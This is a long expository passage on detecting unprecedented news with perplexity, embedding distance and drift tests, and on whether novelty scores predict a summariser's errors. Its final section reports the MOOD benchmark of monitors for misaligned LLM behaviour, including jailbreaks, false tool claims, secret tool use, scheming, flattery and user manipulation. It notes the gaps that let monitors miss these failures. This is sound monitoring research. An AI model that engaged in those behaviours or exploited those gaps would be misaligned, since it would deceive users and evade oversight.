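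"An earthquake off the coast of Chile has killed at least four million people, officials said on Tuesday." The deadliest earthquakes on record killed several hundred thousand people. After "at least four", the model might give "million" a probability of 1 in 5,000, a surprisal of 12.3 bits. This raises the report's total by 9 bits, but its average by only 0.02 bits a token. Subtracting the entropy from the token's surprisal should make it stand out from ordinary figures. The report otherwise resembles hundreds of earthquake reports, so its averaged embedding should be close to theirs. The scores would probably rise least for this report. That is a problem for the office, because pandemics and banking panics often differ from earlier, smaller ones mainly in scale.

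A wire report might begin, "Astronomers said on Tuesday that a radio signal from a nearby star contained a message from an intelligent civilisation." Novels and films have told this story many times, so a general model may predict the report more easily than an article on pension reform, and its perplexity could be below average. Comparing a wire model with a general model would probably add only a few bits, as with the bank report. The distance from past wire reports is the most promising score, because the subject affects almost every sentence and so shifts the average embedding more than one strange word would. But the wire's science reports already cover telescopes and the search for alien life, which would keep the distance small.

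| Report | Average perplexity | Most surprising tokens | Distance from past reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Ordinary or slightly low | Raised, like any new name | Ordinary |
| Navy | Ordinary | Raised on a few common words | Ordinary or low |
| Earthquake | Ordinary | Raised on one word | Ordinary |
| Alien signal | Ordinary or low | Ordinary | Slightly raised |

Like the navy report, the bank report combines common words, and like the alien signal, it has precedents in fiction, so it would probably get similar scores.

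These predictions are too pessimistic if an unprecedented event makes the whole report harder to predict, not only its first sentences. A reporter covering the bank collapse has no standard phrases for what happens next, and the model has no similar reports to rely on. If surprisal rises by half a bit on half of the report's tokens, the average rises by 0.25 bits, or half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.64. The results of Lazaridou and colleagues make this effect plausible, because small increases on many common nouns mattered more overall than large increases on a few new names. However, a good model uses the opening sentence to predict the rest, so the effect may shrink as models improve.

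More capable models might also assign different surprisal to the words that report the event. A model trained on more text about banks should assign a lower probability to all eleven losing their records on the same night, which would raise the surprisal of those words. But it has also been trained on more thrillers, where such events are more common, and this could lower the surprisal. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is larger.

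### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare reports of unprecedented and ordinary events from the same news agencies. The reports should all date from at least several months after the scoring model's stated cutoff, because its training data partly covers the months around that date.

To decide which events count as unprecedented, two editors could read a one-line description of each event and judge whether anything of the same kind and scale had happened in the period the reference set covers. They should do this before anyone computes a score, or the scores may influence the labels. The test should include only the agency's first full report on each event, because later reports reuse terms introduced in the first and are not independent of it.

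Each report of an unprecedented event needs about 20 ordinary reports for comparison, from the same agency, desk and week and with nearly the same number of tokens. Matching by week removes most of the differences in dates and names that separate the pages in WikiMIA. Some of the ordinary reports must describe familiar kinds of bad news, such as the failure of a single bank or an earthquake that kills forty people. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising the vocabulary of disasters.

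The test also needs a baseline that uses no language model, as Das and colleagues recommend for membership inference. If a classifier based only on words does as well as perplexity, the office could use a word list instead. Journalists often write "unprecedented" or "for the first time" in these reports, so a word list might do quite well. No event should appear in both the classifier's training and test data. On one of the collections Das and colleagues examined, which contained book passages, their word classifier's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when they kept each author's books on one side of the split. They also found that two sets of texts can be similar on average but differ in their unusual examples, so the baseline should also be compared with perplexity at low false alarm rates.

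The result would be easier to interpret with two scoring models from the same family, one with training data that ends before the events and one with training data that includes them, such as LLaMA and Llama 2 for articles from 2021. Some articles have high perplexity under both models because of their style, so the comparison should use the gap between the two scores. If the event itself is unfamiliar to the older model, its perplexity should exceed the newer model's by more on reports of unprecedented events than on ordinary reports from the same week. The models differ in more than their training dates, so it should first be checked that they score similarly on articles from before both cutoffs.

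An easier first experiment would use edited pairs. A researcher would take a real report, such as one on a single failed bank, and change only the facts that make it ordinary, so that all eleven banks fail. Because the outlet, length, names and style stay the same, any change in the score comes from the event. If the edited version does not reliably score higher than the original, the score cannot detect such events among other reports. If it does, the increase may still be much smaller than the differences between ordinary reports, so the experiment can rule out a score but cannot show that it works.

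The number of unprecedented events limits the precision of the main test. With 50 unprecedented reports and 1,000 ordinary ones, a measured AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.68. That is narrow enough to distinguish a weak signal from none, but not to rank two detectors with similar scores. Adding ordinary reports would barely narrow the interval, so the researchers would have to collect more unprecedented events, over several years or from several countries.

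Finally, the test should measure how many of the 50 events each score flags at a threshold that gives one false alarm a night, or 0.33% of 300 reports. A score that flagged ten of them would be worth running even if its AUROC were modest.

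## Watching a stream of news for change

A rise in surprisal that is too small to detect in one report can be obvious in the average of several hundred, because the chance differences between reports largely cancel out. The office could therefore track the average surprisal of the whole night's wire as well as the surprisal of each report.

### How many reports it takes

Suppose average surprisal per word varies across ordinary reports with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and something in the news raises the mean by 0.06 nats, about the smaller of the two gaps that Lazaridou and colleagues found on later news. The difference between a random new report and a random old one then has a mean of 0.06 nats and a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57. The new report scores higher in only 54% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.54.

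The average of *n* independent reports has a standard deviation of 0.4 / √*n*. To keep false alarms at 1%, the office sets its threshold 2.33 of these standard deviations above the ordinary mean. To catch the rise 90% of the time, it needs the raised mean to lie another 1.28 above the threshold, so

0.06 = (2.33 + 1.28) × 0.4 / √*n*

which gives an *n* of about 580, or two nights of the wire.

| Reports averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of detecting the rise |
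|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 20% |
| 300 (one night) | 0.023 | 61% |
| 580 | 0.017 | 90% |

This assumes the office knows the ordinary mean precisely, which is reasonable with several years of reports. If it instead compared the new reports with an equally large sample of old ones, both averages would be uncertain, and it would need about 1,160 of each.

The calculation also assumes that scores rise across the whole stream. If 60 of the night's 300 reports concern a banking collapse and each scores 0.3 nats higher than usual, the mean rises by 0.06. If only 15 do, it rises by 0.015. The number of reports needed to detect a rise grows with the inverse square of its size, so the office would need about 9,300 reports, a month's worth, to detect the smaller one. It could detect the change sooner by watching each desk separately. If those 15 are among 60 business reports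 a night, the business average rises by 0.075 and about 370 reports are enough, which takes six nights. However, each extra desk adds false alarms.

### Repeated stories and changing lengths

Reports from a crisis are not independent. Sixty reports on the bank collapse share the same names, quotations and background paragraphs, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If reports come in groups of *m* and two reports in the same group have a correlation of *r*, then

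effective number of reports = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If reports come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a night of 300 reports carries as much information about the mean as 81 independent ones. If the office had assumed independence when it set its threshold for 1% false alarms, the alarm would go off on about 11% of ordinary nights. The 60 reports on the bank collapse would count as about three independent ones.

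The office can avoid most of this problem by treating each night as one observation. It computes the average for each of the past 365 nights and sets the threshold so that only the three or four highest exceed it. Those averages already reflect how much reports from the same night resemble one another. Nights can still depend on one another, since a long trial or a football tournament can raise the average for weeks.

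A change in the mix of report lengths can also move the average when the news hasn't changed. In the earlier example of opening tokens, a 20-token flash averaged 5.5 bits a token and a 500-token report 3.1, a difference of 1.7 nats. Replacing 11 of the night's 300 full reports with flashes would raise the average by 0.06 nats, which is as large as the effect the office is looking for. Breaking news does bring more flashes, but counting the flashes would measure that more directly. To keep length out of the score, the office can average the scores within each range of lengths and combine those averages with fixed weights, such as each range's share of last year's reports.

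### Unusual wording and the stock market

Finance researchers have tested whether the average novelty of news is informative about the economy. Mamaysky and Glasserman (2016), in *Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?*, began with over 600,000 articles from 1996 to 2014 about 50 large banks, insurers and property companies. They kept 367,331 after removing press releases, data tables and later versions of the same story.

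They scored four-word phrases by how often the fourth word had followed the first three in earlier news. In September 2008, "the collapse of Lehman" and "cut its price target" each contained one negative word, but only the first was unusual. The earlier news covered two years and ended three months before the month they were scoring. Without that gap, a new phrase would stop looking unusual almost at once. The words "a failed hedging" had never occurred before May 2012, when "a failed hedging strategy" appeared 53 times after a large trading loss at JPMorgan. If the earlier news used to score June had included May, "strategy" would have looked like the only possible next word. The office can avoid the same problem by waiting some weeks before adding new reports to the calibration set.

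Mamaysky and Glasserman then tried to predict each company's implied volatility, the size of the share-price swings that option prices imply. Compared with a baseline that used only the company's share of all articles, adding the share of negative phrases explained 14 percentage points more of the variation, adding the unusualness of those phrases explained 9 points more, and adding the product of the two explained 22 points more. The gain was much smaller once they included past volatility and returns, which investors can already see, but the product still did best. Market-wide volatility responded slowly, peaking about four months after a rise in unusual negative news. In a January 2017 version, Glasserman and Mamaysky add that unusual positive news forecast lower volatility.

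Unusual wording may need this help because much of it is trivial. In September 2008, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the negative phrase that contributed most to the score came from New York Stock Exchange notices of unmatched orders. The imbalances were suddenly in the millions, which changed the format of the number. The crisis probably caused those imbalances, but a new notice template would have raised the score in the same way. Mamaysky and Glasserman also found that a single phrase, repeated often in articles about one company, could distort the total for the whole market, so they built the market measure from the movement shared by the separate company series.

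In *New News is Bad News*, Glasserman, Mamaysky and Qin (2023) replaced phrase counts with a neural network. They scored 1.6 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The network was tiny by present standards, with 177,488 parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Every month they retrained it on all of the previous month's articles, half of those from the month before, a quarter from the month before that, and so on back to the sixth month. They then computed the average surprisal of the next month's articles, which they call entropy, and subtracted the average from a year earlier.

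The test required a small network because the web text used to train a large language model already covers the events in it. An office that tested its monitor on 2008 news with a current model would have the same problem.

A rise of one standard deviation in the 12-month change, 0.061 nats, was associated with a market return about 2.8 percentage points lower over the following year, or 2.7 points lower when the pandemic was left out. The same rise was also associated with an unemployment rate 0.7 points higher a year later.

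The forecasts were weak in absolute terms. When Glasserman and colleagues predicted each year's return from past data alone, the measure reduced the squared error by 2.4% to 5.1% in four of five variants, compared with predicting the recent average, and increased it slightly in the fifth. Most of the other predictors they tried did worse than the average every time. The statistical significance is also probably overstated, because returns for neighbouring 12-month periods share 11 months, but the standard errors allow for correlation over only four. The data contain about 25 separate years. Columbia Business School, where all three authors work, lists *New News is Bad News* without a journal.

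For monitoring, the usual size of the changes matters more than the forecasts. The archive holds about 5,000 articles a month. If they were independent, with the spread of 0.4 nats assumed above, the difference between two monthly averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. The actual figure is 0.061, nearly eight times larger. Retraining the network may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that the average surprisal of news varies considerably from year to year for many reasons. A rise of 0.06 nats in that archive would therefore be easy to detect but normal.

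### Whether the rise comes before the crisis

The 12-month change was high during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, at about the same time as the VIX, an index of expected stock market swings. The 12-month change also had separate peaks in January 2007, November 2010 and October 2014, and Glasserman and colleagues looked at which articles caused them.

In January 2007, some of the highest scores went to articles about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies. One article reported a warning that slow reform of the companies "leaves the economy at risk", and the network gave "risk" a low probability in that phrase. The probability rose sharply in late 2007 and in 2008, the year the government took control of both companies. In this case the unusual wording came before the crisis. The peak in November 2010 coincided with the strain on Ireland's finances, when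 the network gave "default" a low probability after "Ireland will be forced to". The peak in October 2014 coincided with the end of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which the markets had expected.

Alarms in those months would therefore have given an editor one early warning, one report of trouble already under way, and one scheduled announcement. Three peaks chosen in hindsight can't show how often a peak comes before the event.

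The network is trained only on past articles, so its predictions lag behind events. After "the securities and exchange commission issued an", the probability it gave to "emergency" spiked during the financial crisis and again during the pandemic. Once retraining has made such words probable, they add little surprisal, so the score can fall while the crisis continues. Without retraining, surprisal tends to rise as the training data gets older. In *New News is Bad News*, Glasserman and colleagues also scored each month's articles with the network from a year earlier. On average, surprisal under the old network rose by 0.154 nats over the year, and retraining lowered it by 0.162.

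An office that left its scoring model unchanged for a year could expect a rise of similar size from time alone. A night's average would then be more than six standard deviations above the mean from a year ago, even if nothing unusual had happened. If the rise is steady, it is about 0.013 nats a month, so comparing tonight with the past few weeks removes most of it. That comparison would also partly hide a crisis that builds up over several months.

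These studies also use a longer timescale than the office does. They average a month of news and forecast the next several months, while eleven banks can lose their records in one night.

### When coverage narrows

Using average surprisal to detect a crisis assumes that the crisis makes news harder to predict. A crisis can also make news stories more alike, because every news desk covers the same event.

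Kuhlen and Preston (2021), in *News Entropy*, measured this on 763,887 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published between 1984 and 2017. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each month's text belongs to each group. From the shares of 180 topics they computed

news entropy = −sum over the topics of share × log₂(share)

The result is highest, at 7.49 bits, when every topic gets equal space, and 0 when one topic gets all of it. Kuhlen and Preston's entropy therefore falls in a crisis, as coverage concentrates on fewer topics, while the entropy Glasserman and colleagues measure rises because the wording becomes harder to predict.

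The monthly figure mostly stayed between 7.2 and 7.4 bits, equivalent to even coverage of about 147 to 169 topics. It dropped sharply around the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Gulf and Iraq wars, then recovered quickly. Industrial output tended to fall after such drops. But the lowest value came with the 2016 presidential election, and the overall figure did not show the collapse of technology shares in the early 2000s, although a version that used only economic topics did. Concentrated coverage therefore indicates that editors think an event is important, whether or not anything like it has happened before. The series also drifted downwards after 2000, with a statistical break in August 2008, so a threshold from the 1990s would have raised alarms for years.

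*News Information Decoupling* (Nielbo, Baglini and colleagues, 2021) studied the front pages of four national Danish newspapers from December 2019 to June 2020. It measured how far each article's mix of topics differed from the mixes of the previous seven days. The paper reports that this novelty fell in *Politiken* and *Berlingske* between Denmark's first case of Covid-19, on 27 February, and the lockdown on 13 March. Although the pandemic was major news, novelty fell because each day's front page resembled those of the days before.

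Whether novelty scores rise or fall depends on the reference. The lockdown articles looked unusually familiar compared with the previous week, but they would probably have looked novel compared with the front pages of 2019. An office that compares tonight's wire with the past few weeks, to avoid the drift described above, should therefore also look for falling scores.

Nielbo and colleagues paired novelty with a second measure, resonance, which is an article's difference from the previous week minus its difference from the following week. It is high when an article breaks with the past and later articles follow it. Normally the two measures rise together, but during the outbreak the link nearly vanished in *Berlingske* and reversed in *Politiken*. Nielbo and colleagues call this pattern a signature of catastrophes, although they derived it from one catastrophe and ask whether events such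 as a moon landing would produce it too. A related paper, *When no news is bad news* (Nielbo, Haestrup and colleagues, 2021), uses the pattern to look for the dates on which the news changed. A drawback of resonance for an overnight alarm is that it can't be computed until a week later.

A faster version counts how many other agencies carry the same story. Mizuno, Ohnishi and Watanabe (2015), in *Novel and topical business news and their impact on stock market activities*, used over 90 million English-language business articles from 2003 to 2014. They called an article novel if no similar article came before it, and topical if many other agencies sent similar ones. Share prices and trading responded significantly to articles that were both. If eight agencies send versions of the bank report within an hour, the office learns that the story is topical, which it could not have learned from a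 score for the first report.

A monitor that tracks only the mean distance from the reference average can miss such a narrowing. Take one direction of the embedding in which ordinary reports have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They contribute 1 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Now suppose that crisis coverage gathers around 0.8 with a variance of only 0.36. Its average contribution is

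0.8² + 0.36 = 1.00

so the mean distance hasn't moved at all. The reports have shifted by 0.8 standard deviations and crowded together, and the two changes cancel exactly. If the coverage had gathered around 0 instead, the mean distance would have fallen, and a monitor that looks only for high values would have ignored it. The office can catch both cases by tracking the average embedding and the spread around it separately.

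### Comparing whole distributions

Means and spreads still miss other changes, such as one broad group of reports splitting into two. A two-sample test compares two whole collections of texts to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new texts on a single number, such as perplexity. For every possible value, it computes the share of old texts and the share of new texts that score below that value, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. To use it on embeddings, people test each number in the embedding separately and apply a stricter limit to allow for the many tests. With 2,560 numbers and an overall limit of 5%, each test needs a p-value of about 0.00002 or lower.

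The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that this procedure misses changes that affect only correlations. Suppose chatty reports used to contain few figures and now contain many. If the overall distributions of chattiness and of the number of figures stay the same, the test finds nothing.

A kernel test avoids this by comparing whole embeddings. It first defines the similarity of two texts as

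similarity = e^(−distance² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. If σ is very large, the test sees little beyond a shift in the mean, and if it is very small, almost every pair looks unrelated. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = average similarity within the old texts + average similarity within the new texts − 2 × average similarity between old and new texts

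If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two old reports, 0.70 between two reports from a crisis night, and 0.52 between an old report and a new one. The crisis reports are more similar to each other because they cover the same event. The result is then 0.50 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.16. Narrower coverage directly increases the result by raising the average similarity between new reports.

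To get a p-value, the office can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times, recompute the statistic each time, and find the fraction of shuffles that give a value at least as high as the original. It should keep each night's reports under the same label when shuffling. If it shuffles the labels of single reports, any story that runs through one night's reports can make that night look significantly different from the others.

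Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, tried both tests on short news items. Their reference set was 15,000 items about world affairs, business and science. The new sets had 5,000 items each, of which between 0% and 100% were about sport, a subject missing from the reference set. They drew five sets for each percentage of sport. The table gives the average p-values for three ways of turning an item into a vector: compressed weighted word counts, Doc2Vec (a small network that learns a vector for each document), and shortened Doc2Vec vectors.

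| Vectors | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, no sport | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 10% sport | Kernel test, no sport | Kernel test, 10% sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Shortened Doc2Vec | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With 25% sport or more, every average p-value was 0.00. But p-values were also low when nothing had changed. They averaged between 0.00 and 0.21 instead of about 0.5, and with word counts the kernel test found a change every time. The likely cause is that Sodar and Sekseria fitted the vectors to the reference items, which then look different from any new ones, just as a Mahalanobis detector fits its own reference texts too well. The figures for 10% sport therefore overstate how well both tests detect a new subject that makes up a tenth of the stream, and their true power could be much lower with the false-alarm rate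 held to 5%.

The experiment was also easier than the office's problem, because sport has its own vocabulary and the wire takes more than two weeks to carry 5,000 items.

Another two-sample test uses a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. The office takes equal numbers of embeddings from last month and this week, trains a simple classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 300 independent texts held out, its standard deviation would then be 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 57% would be significant at the 1% level.

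This test is useful in practice because the office can give an editor a list of the texts that the classifier most confidently labels as new. But the classifier will use anything that separates the two periods, including dates and names, as Das and colleagues' word classifiers did with old and new Wikipedia pages. The office should remove dates before running the test and, as in the other tests, keep all reports on one event on the same side of the split.

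Any two weeks of news differ, so with enough texts all these tests will detect a difference. The office needs to know whether this week differs from the last more than weeks usually do. It can run the same test on the 51 pairs of neighbouring weeks in the past year and raise an alarm only when the new result is higher than all of them. If ordinary weeks are comparable, this will cause about one false alarm a year. The past pairs also contain repeated stories, changes in length and slow drift, so the threshold allows for these without a formula.

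## Whether a high novelty score predicts the model's mistakes

An editor who gets a novelty alarm learns that a report, or a week of reports, looks unusual. The office might also want to use the scores to hold back summaries the assistant probably got wrong, but that works only if unusual texts cause most of the mistakes.

### Novel or familiar, right or wrong

A text can be familiar or novel, and the assistant can summarise it correctly or not. All four combinations occur.

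| | Correct summary | Wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | A report on interest rates becomes "The central bank raised rates by a quarter point" | A company's profit fell from 60 million to 40 million, and the summary has it rising |
| Novel text | The bank report becomes "All eleven commercial banks lost their account records" | An article about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp becomes "All images are copyrighted" |

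The crisp article is a real case from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. Ren and colleagues' BBC-trained summariser wrote that summary, and human raters gave it the lowest possible mark. A novelty detector separates the rows of the table, but the office would use it to separate the columns.

Suppose the assistant summarises 1,000 reports, of which 50 are novel. If it gets 10% of the novel reports and 2% of the familiar ones wrong, it makes 5 mistakes on novel reports and 19 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 50 novel reports, catching 5 of the 24 mistakes but also flagging 45 correct summaries. Novel reports would account for most of the mistakes only if the assistant got more than 38% of those reports wrong.

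### How people rated the summaries

Ren and colleagues measured how closely the two problems coincide. They ran their summariser on 100 texts from each of four collections and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate each summary from 1 to 5, judging whether it was informative, faithful to the article and fluent. Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers used the median.

The average rating was 3.49 for BBC articles, 3.12 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.25 for Reddit stories and 1.88 for chat dialogues. Quality therefore fell with distance from the training data, but it fell only slightly when just the publisher changed. An automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one fell by more than half between the BBC and CNN articles. Human summaries of CNN articles are several sentences long and those of BBC articles are one sentence, so the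 summariser scored lower on CNN articles because it wrote in the BBC's style.

They then tested how well each score ranked the summaries by quality, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking, and a τ of 0 is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.256 means the score puts 63% of pairs in the right order. In the table, the support score comes from a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary, and the distances are relative Mahalanobis distances.

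| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Support score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Distance of the article | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distance of the summary | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
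| Perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity ranked the BBC summaries moderately well but the chat summaries hardly at all, so the model's confidence was least useful on the chat dialogues, where its summaries were worst. With 100 summaries per collection, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the τ of 0.068 on the chat dialogues is indistinguishable from zero.

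The article's embedding distance predicts summary quality better than perplexity does in the last column, which merges the collections, but it barely predicts quality within any single collection. About three quarters of the pairs in the merged set compare texts from different collections. The distance ranked many of those pairs correctly because it separates chat dialogues from other texts, and the summariser handled chat dialogues badly. The office's reports all come from one wire service, so the single-collection results apply to them, and a report's distance is almost no help in predicting whether its summary is good.

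Combining the scores helped mainly on shifted texts. One combination adds percentile ranks, so a summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 125 and ranks as worse than one at the 60th and 55th, which scores 115. The other is a linear regression that Ren and colleagues fitted on a tenth of the data, using the automatic word-overlap measure as its target. The regression raised τ on the merged set from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.422. On BBC articles, neither combination improved on perplexity, and the support score did better than both.

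### Refusing the worst-scoring texts

Ren and colleagues used each score to decide when the system should abstain, which they called selective generation. They removed the worst-scoring share of the texts, averaged the ratings of the rest, and repeated this for every possible share. If a score is good, they remove the bad summaries first, so the average rises quickly. They measured each score by the area under the resulting curve, which was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.469 for the support score, 0.474 for the distance of the summary and 0.481 for the regression. The best combination improved on perplexity by about 5%.

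Much of the gain came from refusing whole collections of texts. The combination of perplexity and the summary's distance removed Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and kept every BBC and CNN article until more than 30% of all texts had been refused. Summarising only news, without using any score, would have discarded half the texts and raised the average rating from about 2.7 to 3.3.

Perplexity did better than embedding distance on translation. Ren and colleagues graded the translations with BLEURT, a model that compares them with human ones. Over all ten test sets, perplexity had a τ of 0.286, the relative distance of the source sentence had 0.195, and the two combined had 0.361. The distance beat perplexity only when the system refused more than 65% of the sentences. The law texts are labelled novel but share many words with the training data. They had the highest translation quality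 of any set, at 0.781 against 0.674 for the familiar test set, so a system that refused texts by their label would have refused the ones it translated best.

The summariser dates from 2022 and did one task. A current instruction-following assistant has probably seen plenty of chat dialogues and would summarise them better. The dialogues would still lie far from a reference set of BBC articles, but if their summaries were as good as the others, distance would be only weakly related to summary quality.

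### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty measures only doubt between known labels. If so, using it to detect novel inputs will lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier sorts news reports into sport, business and politics. It may give a recipe a 98% probability of being business because the recipe is full of quantities, and the detector would then miss a novel input. It may also split evenly between sport and business on a report about a football club's bankruptcy, and the detector would then flag the report as novel even though the news wire carries such stories every month.

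Uncertainty scores can mistake ambiguous inputs for novel ones and novel inputs for familiar ones. In one test, the scores separated photographs of several objects, which are ambiguous but familiar, from truly novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Another test used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs correctly. At the usual uncertainty threshold, over 95% of pairs from the SNLI dataset and over 92% from QNLI passed as familiar, although both datasets were new to the model.

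The BART result is weaker evidence about mistakes than about novelty, because a score can fail to detect a new source and still predict errors well. SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have labelled many SNLI pairs correctly, in which case its low uncertainty was appropriate.

They describe two separate faults in embedding distance. First, novel features can overlap familiar ones, as the dogs overlapped the cats. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a simple classifier on features from both groups, an advantage no real detector has, and counted its remaining errors as irreducible. Second, the Mahalanobis distance includes many directions that are irrelevant to a given kind of novelty. Keeping only the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one novel collection made detection worse on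 others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

Li and colleagues add that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs come from the same distribution with its mean shifted to 2. A model that fits the familiar numbers perfectly scores each number by its distance from 0, so it flags −3 as readily as 3, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model with a mean far below 0 fits the familiar numbers badly, but its score rises with the number, which gives the best possible AUROC of 0.921, though choosing this model would require knowing where the novel numbers lie.

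Some researchers argue that the usual remedies don't remove the problem. Adding a distance to an uncertainty score helped some image models on some datasets but not others. Uncertainty that comes from having too little data shrinks as a model learns from more familiar data, which makes that uncertainty less useful for detecting novel inputs. Training an image classifier to be unsure about unusual pictures lowered its accuracy by over 10% on pictures that differed only in style.

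They therefore ask developers to decide whether a model should handle unusual inputs or report them. The office wants its assistant to summarize the bank report correctly and also flag it as unusual, but a single score can't be trained for both.

### Distance and confident mistakes

One reply is that the objection about labels applies to classifiers. A distance can be computed without labels, so the recipe need not be assigned to sport, business or politics. Barkley and colleagues take this position. They note that current models give confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data, and argue that the hidden states of a large pretrained model already hold the information a detector needs. With an unmodified image model and no labels, their ReSCOPED detector separated two collections of small, similar photographs with an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results of models fine-tuned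 for the purpose.

This answers part of the criticism, but broad pretraining does not fully remove the overlap. Li and colleagues tested one of the largest pretrained image models and still found over 5% irreducible error on two collections that are hard to tell apart. The best detector also performed much worse than a classifier trained on both collections, and much of that gap came from irrelevant feature directions.

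The case for embedding distance is stronger for confident mistakes. If a model gives a high probability to a wrong answer, no score based on its output probabilities will reveal the error, but a distance might. For example, on Ren and colleagues' chat dialogues, perplexity barely ranked the summaries by quality (τ = 0.068), while the embedding distance of the summary did better (τ = 0.314). "All images are copyrighted" is probably another example. The summariser may well have found this stock phrase easy to predict, but it looks nothing like a BBC summary.

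In both examples, the summary's embedding distance was the useful one. Barkley and colleagues scored inputs but did not check whether the flagged ones led to wrong answers.

### When the mistake is misaligned behaviour

Another kind of failure is misaligned behaviour, in which an assistant deceives its user or works against the user's interests. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novelty scores help catch it. Its benchmark, MOOD, seems to have been called MAAD in an earlier version.

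Developers often run a guard model beside an assistant, a classifier that reads each conversation and judges whether it is safe. Commercial guard models have already trained on most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules
- claims that a software tool worked when it failed or did not exist
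- secret use of tools
- insecure computer code
- scheming
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations, then measured its recall, the share of misaligned conversations it flagged. They combined two scores by adding a multiple of the novelty score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of failure, so the choice did not depend on the new kinds. The table gives results for guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

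| Monitor | Average recall on the seven failures | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score of five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model, perplexity and distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the most useful single addition. Among Qwen models, the best combination using a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger that had no novelty score. Perplexity and distance together raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%, but every monitor caught less than 2% of the insecure code. Perplexity did badly on false claims about tools because only a few tokens in those conversations were unusual and the average hid them, as happens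 with the bank report.

The guard model alone classified all the Swahili chats correctly, but adding embedding distance made it flag nearly all of them. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, the share flagged fell to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This fix requires someone to notice the problem and collect examples.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 ordinary conversations, 100 harmless ones of a new kind, and 10 misaligned ones of a new kind. If the new harmless kind behaved like Swahili, the guard model alone would catch about 4 of the 10 failures and raise 100 false alarms. Adding the distance would catch between 4 and 5 failures and raise about 198 false alarms. Whether the improvement is worth the extra false alarms depends on how bad a missed failure is.

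The seven failures in MOOD differ from the training conversations in what the user asked or how the assistant behaved. For scheming, flattery and control, the user's prompts came from the same source as in training. MOOD therefore measures whether novelty scores help detect unfamiliar misconduct. None of the failures arose from a novel event in the world, so MOOD can't show whether an assistant misbehaves when the news is unprecedented, or whether a monitor would detect it.

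### Other signals on the bank report

The bank report should get a modest distance score whichever side of the argument about distance is right. The distance is easy to compute because it needs no labels, but the report is still close to the other business reports. The assistant's uncertainty should also be low, because the report states plainly what happened.

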